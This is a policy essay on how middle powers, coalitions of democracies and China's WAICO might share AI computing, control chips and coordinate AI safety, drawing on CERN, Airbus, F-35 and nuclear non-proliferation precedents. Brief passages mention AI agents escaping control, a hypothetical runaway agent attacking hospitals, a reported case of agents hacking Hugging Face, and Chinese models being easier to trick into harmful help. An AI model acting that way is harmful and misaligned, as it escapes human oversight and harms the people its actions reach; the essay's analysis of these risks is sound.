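The EU hopes to raise €30 billion for its gigafactories. Amazon, Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together spend that much in less than three weeks. The money would still more than pay for a leading cluster in 2028 if Europe put it all in one place. If Europe divided it equally among seven sites, each would get about a quarter of the cost of such a cluster.

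The cost projections may also be too low. They assume that past growth continues, which would put a leading training run at $1.15 billion in 2026, whereas the *Blueprint* notes that Anthropic's chief executive had predicted $5 billion to $10 billion. A laboratory also has to pay for many experiments besides its main run, and for building a better model soon afterwards. A coalition might therefore reach the frontier once but be unable to afford to stay there.

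Brookings draws a different conclusion from the same gap. It sees little sense in paying for another general-purpose model when Chinese companies publish cheap ones that are nearly as good. It recommends AI for factories, power grids, railways and hospitals instead. China is strong in these areas too, accounting for 54 percent of the world's new industrial robots in 2024. The coalition would therefore sell to buyers who care more about who controls a system than about its price.

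The proposed starting point is Noetra, a Japanese project, backed by 44 investors, to build models for robots and other machines. Noetra plans a general model for around fiscal year 2028 and a robotics model for around 2030. A small group of governments and companies could finance a joint project with Noetra and promise to buy the results, and others could join later.

### CERN, Airbus, EuroHPC and the F-35

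Supporters of a joint project often cite the European particle physics laboratory CERN and the aircraft maker Airbus as precedents. EuroHPC, which buys supercomputers for Europe, is a closer match. In the F-35 fighter program, one partner leads and the others pay for different levels of membership.

| | Who decides | Who gets the work | What happens when a partner leaves |
|---|---|---|---|
| CERN | Member states, with one vote each | Scientists from many countries; suppliers compete, with some preference for states that have won little | It loses its vote but can still read the published results |
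| Airbus consortium, 1970–2001 | The partner companies; governments lent money for new aircraft | Each partner built agreed parts | The others have to keep buying its parts or replace its factories |
| EuroHPC | The EU has half the votes and the participating states share the rest | Host states get the machines; users apply for time | It loses access to the shared machines, but a host still has one on its territory |
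| F-35 | Mainly the US government; partners sit on a steering board | Companies from partner countries compete for contracts | The others have to replace its suppliers |

CERN's members pay roughly in proportion to national income. Spain left in 1969 and returned in 1983, and the laboratory kept operating without it. CERN's founding treaty requires it to publish its results and bars it from military work. Those rules would suit research on making AI safe, but a partnership could not publish a model that is good at breaking into computers. CERN's annual budget is little more than a billion Swiss francs, and a leading training run in 2028 would cost several times that.

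At Airbus, British companies built the wings, German companies built sections of the fuselage and Spanish companies built the tail. The British government withdrew in 1969, but Hawker Siddeley, the British wing maker, stayed as a contractor. British Aerospace bought a 20 percent share ten years later. Its successor sold that share in 2006, and a factory in Wales still makes the wings. Dividing the work can therefore hold a project together after a government leaves, but it also makes a poor supplier hard to drop. Training an AI model is harder to divide than building an aircraft because the researchers have to work closely together. Members could more easily divide the data centres, data preparation, testing and applications.

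Brookings attributes Airbus's success to its being a company with its own capital, responsibility for delivery and binding orders from customers. It contrasts this with Gaia-X, a European cloud project that had a standards association, little capital and no product that any one party was responsible for. Years of work on Gaia-X produced no competitor to the American cloud companies. García-Herrero and Dutta caution that Airbus is an unusually successful example of joint industrial policy.

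EuroHPC gives its funders computing time in proportion to what they pay. It paid for half of the JUPITER supercomputer and can give researchers across its network about half of the machine's time. If it divided that half equally among its 39 participating states, each would get the equivalent of about 300 chips. Researchers instead compete for time, which works well for many small projects but less well for a frontier model that needs most of a machine for months. To train such a model, EuroHPC would have to give one project priority over many national users.

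Partners in the F-35 fighter program paid for its development in tiers. Britain contributed about $2 billion, Italy about $1 billion, the Netherlands about $800 million, and five others, including Canada and Turkey, much less. Higher payments bought more influence over the design but not control. In 2006 the United States promised Britain enough technology to operate its aircraft independently, after Britain threatened to leave. When the United States removed Turkey from the program in 2019, Turkey lost the aircraft it had ordered, and the manufacturers had to find new sources for more than 900 parts. Tiers let small states join cheaply, but in an AI project with one dominant funder, such as France or Germany, they could leave the other members dependent on that funder instead of the United States.

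### What governments agreed in 2026

Canada has done the most to turn these ideas into agreements. In January its prime minister, Mark Carney, told the World Economic Forum that middle powers "aren't powerless" (Carney 2026, *‘The Old Order is Not Coming Back’*). On 30 October Canada and the EU launched an Alliance for the Future, which is to draw on "a variable geometry of like-minded nations" (Prime Minister of Canada 2026, *Canada and the European Union announce new Alliance for the Future*). Variable geometry means choosing different partners for different issues, which produces overlapping circles.

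The EU has taken a similar approach. In the European Council's *Canada and the European Union Building Together an Alliance for the Future* (2026), the two sides promise to work together on cloud services, computing and models, and acknowledge Canada's separate projects with some EU members. The European Commission's *State of the Union 2026* (2026) also promises to keep working with "like-minded partners" on evaluating models and giving early warning of dangers. Canada belongs to Five Eyes and now to EuroHPC, but had not joined Pax Silica by that group's June summit.

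The most concrete step was Canada joining EuroHPC. Canadian researchers and companies can now apply for time on JUPITER, the world's fifth-ranked supercomputer, while Canada's best machine ranks 95th, according to Clubic's *Pour peser davantage dans l'IA face aux États-Unis, l'Europe ouvre ses supercalculateurs*. They will also be able to use the gigafactories. Canada contributes to EuroHPC indirectly, through the €99.3 million it is paying over four years to take part in the EU's research programme. It is also building its own public AI supercomputer for C$890 million and is open to connecting it to the European network, according to BetaKit's *Canada to join European supercomputer program, collaborate on tech priorities*.

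Canada and Germany have gone further and are paying for a joint AI system. In February they signed a declaration of intent on AI and set up a Sovereign Technology Alliance to reduce their dependence on others. The Government of Canada's *Canada and Germany sign AI joint declaration and launch Sovereign Technology Alliance* (2026) named LawZero, a non-profit laboratory in Montréal, as a possible partner. Seven months later, the two governments promised LawZero up to C$300 million. Canada will pay up to C$150 million and Germany up to €100 million, according to Mondaq's *Key Takeaways From All In 2026* (2026).

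LawZero is developing an AI system that reasons about evidence without pursuing goals of its own and could also check the behaviour of other models. LawZero (2026) says it will build its computing capacity in Canada and open an office in Berlin. Its founder, Yoshua Bengio, co-wrote the *Blueprint* with 28 others, but LawZero is much smaller than the partnership the *Blueprint* proposes. LawZero's funding is less than half the *Blueprint*'s estimate of the cost of one leading training run in 2025. With that budget, LawZero might find a safer way to build AI, but it could not match the largest American training runs.

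The two countries are also supporting a commercial alternative. Cohere, a Toronto AI company, agreed in September to merge with Germany's Aleph Alpha. Canada then announced an investment of up to C$1.6 billion in Cohere, which has promised to keep its headquarters in Canada, according to Head Topics' *Canada Invests Up to $1.6 Billion in Cohere AI, Gains Ownership Stake*. Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, said the stake would give the government a say in the company's future. Other middle powers would not get a say through that stake, so Cohere is closer to a national champion with a foreign partner than to Airbus. Its investors also include Nvidia, a US company.

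These agreements do not yet amount to any of the proposed coalitions. Canada and Germany could act quickly because only two governments had to agree. Bringing in Japan, South Korea and the rest of Europe would require rules on voting and ownership that none of the 2026 agreements contains.

### Cost, speed and American chips

Anton Leicht of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace considers sharing computers one of the most obvious short-term steps for middle powers. But he says Europe and Canada still depend on the United States, where companies are building clusters that use a gigawatt of power, about as much as a nuclear reactor produces. Switching will also be harder if the gigafactories open in 2028, because companies and public services will have had two more years to build their work around American systems.

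Most of the alternatives also use American chips. Noetra's cluster will contain about 27,500 Nvidia processors, and JUPITER also uses Nvidia chips. The *Blueprint* acknowledges in a note that computing power in practice means chips from US companies. Brookings expects Washington might respond to a coalition by attaching conditions to chip licences or using security ties to discourage governments from joining. The State Department's draft letter against "duplicative initiatives" could also apply to such a coalition.

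Supporters can reasonably reply that if the United States stops chip exports, the chips already in JUPITER will keep working, whereas an American company can switch off an online model within minutes. Shared machines would therefore make the loss gradual and leave time to negotiate. They would still need spare parts, software updates and eventually new chips, so García-Herrero and Dutta claim only that pooling makes dependence reversible.

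The reply on cost is weaker. Abecassis and colleagues point to DeepSeek in China and Mistral in France, which came close to the frontier while spending less. But leading companies can copy efficient methods and combine them with larger budgets. The *Blueprint* also argues that a project that fell short would still leave its members with data centres, data and trained staff. That is true, but members could get most of those benefits from a cheaper project.

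One such project would run published models on shared computers. The *Blueprint* objects that developers may stop releasing these models and that licences can restrict military use. It also says in one place that they trail the best closed models by more than six months, and in another that they trail by three. A government that has downloaded a model can keep using it if releases stop, although the model will fall further behind. The government would also need to check the model for hidden flaws, especially since many of the best published models are Chinese. Published models are probably good enough as a fallback, so the case for sharing computers is stronger than the case for building a joint frontier model.

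A fallback could even help American companies. The utility in the earlier example should avoid the best American model if the yearly chance of a cut-off exceeds 10 percent. If shared computers reduced its loss in a cut-off from 100 units to 20, it could keep using the model until that chance reached 50 percent. Washington therefore has less reason to oppose this kind of cooperation than the draft letter suggests.

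## Proposals for one coalition of democracies, and the states left outside

Middle powers want to be able to keep their AI running if the United States cuts them off. Three other proposals would instead put the United States at the centre of an arrangement combining export controls, safety rules and the sharing of AI's benefits. They differ most in what they offer states outside the American alliances, above all China.

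### Amodei's plan

The broadest proposal is in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, a June 2026 essay by Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic. His first premise is that AI will soon be the main source of military and economic power. He imagines a data centre doing the work of 100 million geniuses, with ten million assigned to military strategy, ten million to making drones and so on. He suggests that a country three years behind could be like medieval swordsmen facing marines from the Second World War.

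The gap today is much smaller, since the best Chinese models trail the leading American ones by months. The premise therefore depends on the lead growing, either because export controls start to slow China more or because AI speeds up its own development. Amodei calls US export controls a major contributor to the present lead but does not estimate their effect.

He also argues that AI could deepen autocratic repression and perhaps make it permanent, so it matters more than before that the strongest states are democracies. He concludes that democracies should form a coalition and keep increasing both the benefits of membership and the disadvantages of staying out.

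Members would freely share chips and chipmaking machines and deny them to adversaries. Amodei calls the MATCH Act and the AI Overwatch Act a good first step. He also says each member would keep full authority over its own affairs, which is hard to reconcile with the MATCH Act's pressure on the Dutch and Japanese governments. Free sharing is also far from current practice, as Singapore's new licence requirement shows.

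The coalition would extend the rules on AI risk that Amodei wants in the United States. Independent testers would check powerful models for four dangers: hacking, biological weapons, loss of human control, and automated AI research that could make the other three worse. Members would use compatible tests, and governments could block a model that failed. Police and intelligence agencies would also work together against misuse, such as a terrorist group using AI to design a pathogen.

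Members would use AI to defend one another and would help one another defend against AI threats. Together they would ensure they had enough cyber defences, drones, factories and secret computing capacity, and they would share intelligence collected with AI. The essay does not say whether an attack on one member would oblige the others to respond, as it does in NATO, or which members would see which secrets.

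Every member would have to reject AI-enabled repression and adopt safeguards like those Amodei proposes for the United States, which include bans on using fully autonomous weapons at home and on government purchases of personal data in bulk. The United States had adopted neither when he wrote, so the coalition's most important member would not have qualified. Qatar and the United Arab Emirates, which belong to the inner ring of Pax Silica, would find it even harder to qualify. A test strict enough to make the commitment to liberty meaningful would therefore exclude useful partners.

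The coalition would also coordinate its members' response to job losses and spread AI's economic benefits among them, for example by aligning their approval of new medicines. It would begin with like-minded democracies and then admit other states that met its standards. Amodei hopes the whole world will eventually join.

Anthropic has a commercial stake in this plan. It sells access to closed models, while several Chinese competitors publish theirs for anyone to run. Denying those companies chips would slow them down, and common rules would make it easier for Anthropic to sell across the coalition. But Amodei is also asking for governments to have the power to block his own company's products. The case for denying chips deserves the closest scrutiny because that part of the plan would help Anthropic against its rivals.

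### Chips for Peace and Belfield's four institutions

In 2024 the lawyer Cullen O'Keefe proposed "Chips for Peace", named after President Eisenhower's 1953 "Atoms for Peace" speech, which offered other countries help with civilian nuclear technology. The United States and its allies would commit to regulate frontier AI at home, to share the benefits of safe AI widely (especially with countries that would otherwise miss out), and to use tools such as export controls to stop outsiders from undercutting the first two commitments. Like Amodei's plan, O'Keefe's uses chips as leverage, but it makes sharing with poorer countries one of its three commitments, while Amodei mentions developing countries briefly, as places where the coalition could help to spread AI's benefits.

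Haydn Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, separates the tasks that Amodei combines. He describes four institutions:

| Institution | Task | Who takes part |
|---|---|---|
| National regulation | Check large training runs before, during and after training | Each state with frontier developers |
| International AI Agency | Set safeguards, monitor compliance and share benefits | Grows out of the network of AI safety institutes and the AI summits |
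| Secure Chips Agreement | Allow exports of advanced chips only to states with certified regulation | Chip suppliers and the states that buy from them |
| Allied partnership | Train frontier models at heavily secured sites | The United States, its allies and companies |

Suppose Brazil wants to import 50,000 advanced chips. It would first pass a law requiring developers to report large training runs, protect their models from theft and share test results. The international agency would check that Brazil enforced the law and then certify the country, and suppliers could ship the chips. If Brazil stopped inspecting its data centres, it would lose its certificate and its access to new chips. It would not have to join an alliance or give up trade with China.

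The inspections could be fairly discreet. In one method Belfield describes, an auditor sends a mathematical challenge to randomly chosen chips. A chip that doesn't return a solution in time may be busy with an unreported training run. The auditor learns whether the chip is in use but not what it is computing.

The allied partnership would be closed, at least at first. It would start with a pilot project, take over other frontier projects as it grew, and leave agreements with adversaries until last. This order could make the open institutions harder to build. China would have little reason to admit an agency's inspectors while the United States and its allies were building a commanding lead. Belfield expects the institutions to take years or decades, and acknowledges that they would make much less sense if AI stopped depending on huge amounts of computing power.

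His plan is still more useful than Amodei's for dealing with outsiders because it sets a condition they could meet without changing their political systems. China could in principle qualify for chips by regulating its developers and accepting inspections. Under Amodei's plan, it would also have to end its use of AI for repression, which its government is very unlikely to do in order to buy chips.

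### China's World AI Cooperation Organization

China has meanwhile created an organisation that asks for neither. Premier Li Qiang proposed the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO) in July 2025. Twenty-nine states signed its founding agreement on 16 July 2026 in Shanghai, where it will have its headquarters, according to *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026) from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs.

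In *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation*, SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standard-setting, lists 37 members, including eight that joined after the ceremony. Sixteen are in Asia (the list counts Russia there), 13 in Africa, five in Latin America and the Caribbean, and three in Europe: Belarus, Serbia and Georgia. The Chinese foreign ministry put the number at 38 in November, according to *外交部：欢迎并期待更多国家加入世界人工智能合作组织* (曹 and 孙, 2026). SESEC also cites a Chinese estimate that the 37 cover nearly half of the world's territory and population. By current population figures, they have closer to 40 percent of the world's people, many of them in China.

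The founding agreement limits WAICO to civilian AI. Its stated principles include respect for the UN Charter and national sovereignty, a people-centred approach, and an open and non-discriminatory environment for developing AI. WAICO's functions are to match members that need AI with members that can supply it, train people, coordinate standards and rules, and encourage open-source development. President Xi Jinping has promised training for developing countries, regional cooperation centres and an AI weather-warning system.

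Any state may apply to join WAICO, and the agreement sets no political or technical conditions. According to Magliveras (2026), a professor of international law, the governing council seeks consensus but can fall back on a two-thirds vote of the members present and voting. A quorum is two-thirds of the membership, so with 38 members, 26 would have to attend and 18 votes could carry a decision. (Magliveras puts the minimum for the original 29 members at 13 votes, but two-thirds of a quorum of 20 rounds up to 14.) Russia therefore could not block a WAICO decision by itself, as it can in the Wassenaar Arrangement.

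WAICO can start work after only three ratifications. China's legislature provided the first on 6 November, according to Xinhua's *China passes law against cross-border corruption* (2026). The Council of Europe's AI convention needs five, and Magliveras found in August that it still had none, almost two years after it opened for signature. The low threshold lets WAICO start quickly, but it could begin as little more than a Chinese programme with two partners.

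Experts disagree about what WAICO is for. In CEIAS's *China’s World AI Cooperation Organization and the future of AI governance* (2026), Michael Caster of the human rights group ARTICLE 19 argues that China is using it to spread a model of governance that defers to state control of information. Veronika Blablová, a researcher at CEIAS, a Central European institute that studies Asia, sees it mostly as a new framework for work China was already doing with individual countries. She expects Chinese standards to spread more through the models and data centres that members adopt than through official texts. Both views fit the evidence so far, since WAICO has published principles but it is not yet clear how it will apply them.

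WAICO has no members from NATO, the EU or the G7, but some of its members take part in Western-led groups or agreements. Kenya also belongs to the network of institutes that test AI models, Georgia was one of the first ten signatories of the Council of Europe convention, and Brazil has adopted the OECD's AI principles. Kazakhstan belongs to both WAICO and Pax Silica, which is unusual only because those two groups compete most directly. WAICO's members also include democracies such as Brazil and South Africa, so a coalition open only to democracies would not divide the world into the two sides its supporters have in mind.

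### Whether exclusion recruits or repels

Amodei's plan depends on outside states deciding they would be better off inside. The coalition model described earlier supports this when the club benefit exceeds what a state gains by leaving, but that model has only one club. Suppose membership in a coalition of democracies gives a state benefits worth 10 and its conditions impose a burden of 6, for a net gain of 4. A Chinese-led group offers benefits worth 3 and sets no conditions. If the state may join both, it does and gains 7. If the coalition demands exclusivity, the state chooses the coalition, because 4 is more than 3. But if the coalition also adds a human rights condition that imposes a burden of 2 on the state's rulers, the net gain falls to 2 and they choose China's group.

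Pax Silica's rapid growth suggests that many governments want to be close to American technology. But its members promised very little, so their joining does not show that they would accept strict export limits or limits on surveillance.

American exclusion cannot fully explain WAICO either. Li proposed it five months before Pax Silica existed, and SESEC traces WAICO's ideas to a Chinese initiative of 2023. Yet no country had formally announced before the signing ceremony that it would join, according to The Straits Times' *Twenty-nine countries sign agreement to establish global AI cooperation body*. By then Pax Silica was recruiting, and Washington had just cut off and restored foreign access to two Anthropic models. Blablová argues that such rapid changes in American policy could make China look like the more stable partner. The timing is consistent with her argument, but most members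 also had simpler reasons to join, such as free training and good relations with Beijing.

Denying China access encourages it to build a rival supply chain, as ASML's finance chief has argued about chipmaking machines. KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) reported that President Trump said much the same about chips on 20 November.

Other outsiders respond more to what each side offers. A country that needs a cheap model to translate government documents can download a Chinese one without joining anything, so it would lose little by being outside Amodei's coalition. But a country that wants 100,000 advanced chips has fewer alternatives, because Chinese companies cannot easily spare that many. The prospect of exclusion is therefore likely to persuade states with large plans for data centres to join, but to have little effect on the many states that only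 want to use AI.

### Ryan's critique and the nuclear precedent

In *The Limits of a Coalition of Democracies*, Ryan (2026) accepts Amodei's case for regulation but argues that a closed coalition would lack verification and legitimacy. Inspectors have to go where the dangers are, including countries the coalition does not trust. Governments are also more likely to follow rules they helped write. Ryan wants the UN General Assembly to start a process on verifying frontier AI. Ryan also wants the states most exposed to biological and cyber attacks to have a central part in setting standards.

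A simple example shows how much a closed group can achieve. Suppose five companies can build a dangerous model, three inside the coalition and two outside. Each has a 10 percent chance per year of causing a serious accident without rules, and a 1 percent chance with good rules.

| Arrangement | Chance of at least one accident in a year |
|---|---|
| No rules | 41% |
| Rules for the three coalition companies | 21% |
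| The same rules, and denial stops one outside company | 13% |
| Rules for all five companies | 5% |

The coalition alone halves the risk, and successful denial reduces it further. But even if the coalition made its own companies perfectly safe, the two companies outside it would leave a 19 percent chance of an accident. Amodei can argue that denial is available now while an agreement with rivals may never come, and Ryan can reply that only the agreement gets the risk down to 5 percent. The example also assumes that the outside companies do not become more careless as they race to catch up. If they did, the case for denial would be weaker.

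Ryan's two arguments, verification and legitimacy, support including different countries. Verification requires the few countries that can build the most dangerous systems, currently mainly the United States and China. Inspecting Lesotho's data centres would add little to verification, but legitimacy is a reason to include Lesotho, because it would be affected by the results and might have to apply the rules.

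A universal agreement could be slow or impossible to enforce. Ryan describes the best example, the United States' rejection in 2001 of a plan to verify the ban on biological weapons after a decade of work. In 1958 Ireland first proposed what became the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons, which did not take effect until 1970. AI capabilities change too much in 12 years for a treaty to fix technical limits at the start. Ryan's proposal to begin designing verification early is sensible, but it leaves open what governments should do while they wait.

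The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty suggests a way to involve states outside a coalition, because it has about 190 members and works alongside a much smaller group. Members without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them and accept inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency. In return, they may receive civilian nuclear technology, and the five recognised nuclear powers promise to negotiate on disarmament.

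India did not join the treaty, and in 1974 it tested a nuclear device using plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful use. Seven supplier states responded by forming the Nuclear Suppliers Group to agree on conditions for nuclear exports. The founders chose members for what they could supply, so the seven included France, which did not join the treaty until 1992, and the Soviet Union, the main rival of the United States.

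The broad and narrow bodies also made up for each other's weaknesses. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors discovered that Iraq had run a secret weapons programme while belonging to the treaty. The agency had mostly checked sites that Iraq had declared. Suppliers then tightened controls on dual-use goods, and the agency developed a new agreement that gives inspectors access to more places. The suppliers' conditions also rely on inspections, because a seller needs to know what happens to a reactor after delivery.

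In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries could have nuclear weapons by the 1970s, but today nine do. The Non-Proliferation Treaty only partly explains this, since American security guarantees gave countries such as Japan and West Germany less need for their own weapons. The treaty also did not stop North Korea, which announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a weapon in 2006.

In one respect, AI chips are easier to control than nuclear goods. Belfield notes that each dual-use item on the Nuclear Suppliers Group's list has between six and 59 manufacturers, while many steps in the AI supply chain have one to three companies. Large data centres are also hard to hide. But a trained model, unlike plutonium, can be copied over the internet in minutes. Chip controls and inspections are therefore more useful before and during training than after someone has published or stolen a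 model.

Denial and cooperation also coexisted in the nuclear case. American and Soviet diplomats negotiated the treaty while CoCom kept Western computers from the Soviet Union, and the two governments had set up a hotline in 1963. A coalition could likewise refuse to sell China its best chips while negotiating inspections with it, though each new restriction makes those talks harder.

### Allies and Washington talk to Beijing

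Some members of the San Francisco Declaration are already combining the two. Berliner Zeitung's *China und Australien* points out that Australia's new AI dialogue with China does not commit the countries to develop any technology together. China buys about a quarter of Australia's exports, so Australia has an economic reason to keep talking. But the subjects it chose (safety, regulation and use) carry little risk of revealing anything its partners want to protect.

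Singapore's media and technology regulator has done more practical work with a Chinese government research institute, comparing their frameworks for governing AI point by point. Companies operating in both countries could use the comparison to avoid duplicating compliance work. Singapore has made a similar comparison with the American framework, according to The Straits Times' *Amid US-China tech rivalry, Singapore wants to be open to both*. These comparisons fall short of mutual recognition, but they could help Western officials find out which safety requirements China shares.

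Singapore's Prime Minister Lawrence Wong accepts that some separation may be inevitable in sensitive, high-end technology, but he wants other technology to stay open. Two Chinese companies already run commercial self-driving trials in Singapore, and the American company Waymo plans to start there in 2028. Wong's approach would be compatible with narrow export controls but not with a coalition that treated all Chinese AI as a threat.

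The United States has gone further than either ally by negotiating with China about AI accidents. In September its treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, met the Chinese vice premier, He Lifeng, for 12 hours in New York. They agreed to start a formal dialogue and open an "incident line", according to Qazinform's *US, China agree to establish AI security framework ahead of Washington summit*. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) reported that Trump and Xi confirmed the channel at the White House later that week.

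A warning line would be useful if, for example, an American company lost control of an AI agent and it began attacking Chinese hospitals. Chinese officials might mistake this for an attack by the US government. US officials could call to say it was an accident and explain how to block the agent. The danger is real. Bessent cited an incident in which OpenAI's agents hacked the AI platform Hugging Face. But a government that calls also admits a failure and may reveal a weakness, so both sides need to agree in advance on what they must report.

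They have only begun to do that. In *US, China to meet again on AI safety in two months*, Bessent said the next step was to agree on the main dangers, such as uncontrollable agents and non-state hackers. On 10 November he added that both sides expected to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to Head Topics' *Scott Bessent Previews US-China AI Dialogue Ahead of Shenzhen Talks* (2026). After meeting Xi in Shenzhen, Trump announced "joint guardrails" but gave no details. By late November, it was unclear whether the incident line was working.

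The chip dispute could easily interfere. That same week, China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures after Washington tightened its controls, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*. The incident line would be most valuable during such a dispute, so the two governments should agree not to suspend it in retaliation for trade measures.

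### What democracies can do without their rivals

Members of a closed group can share intelligence, repair each other's software, develop military AI and recognise each other's safety tests without China's consent. These tasks depend on trust or compatible laws, and a hostile member would make most of them harder. They can also deny China advanced chips and machines as long as the group includes the key suppliers, whether or not those suppliers are democracies.

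Safety rules for a domestic market fall in between, because they do not stop anyone from downloading an unsafe Chinese model. Blablová cites studies in which some leading Chinese models were easier to trick into giving harmful help than comparable Western ones. If WAICO encouraged better testing of those models, people in democracies would benefit too. Pressing Kenya to leave WAICO would therefore be a mistake, because Kenya's experience in the testing network could help spread good methods within WAICO.

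Accident warnings must involve both the country where an accident starts and the countries it could reach. Limits on developing the most dangerous systems require the participation of every state that can build them, and inspections that each side trusts. For both tasks, a coalition of democracies can prepare proposals, test inspection methods on its own data centres and offer chips in exchange for access, but it cannot replace an agreement with China.
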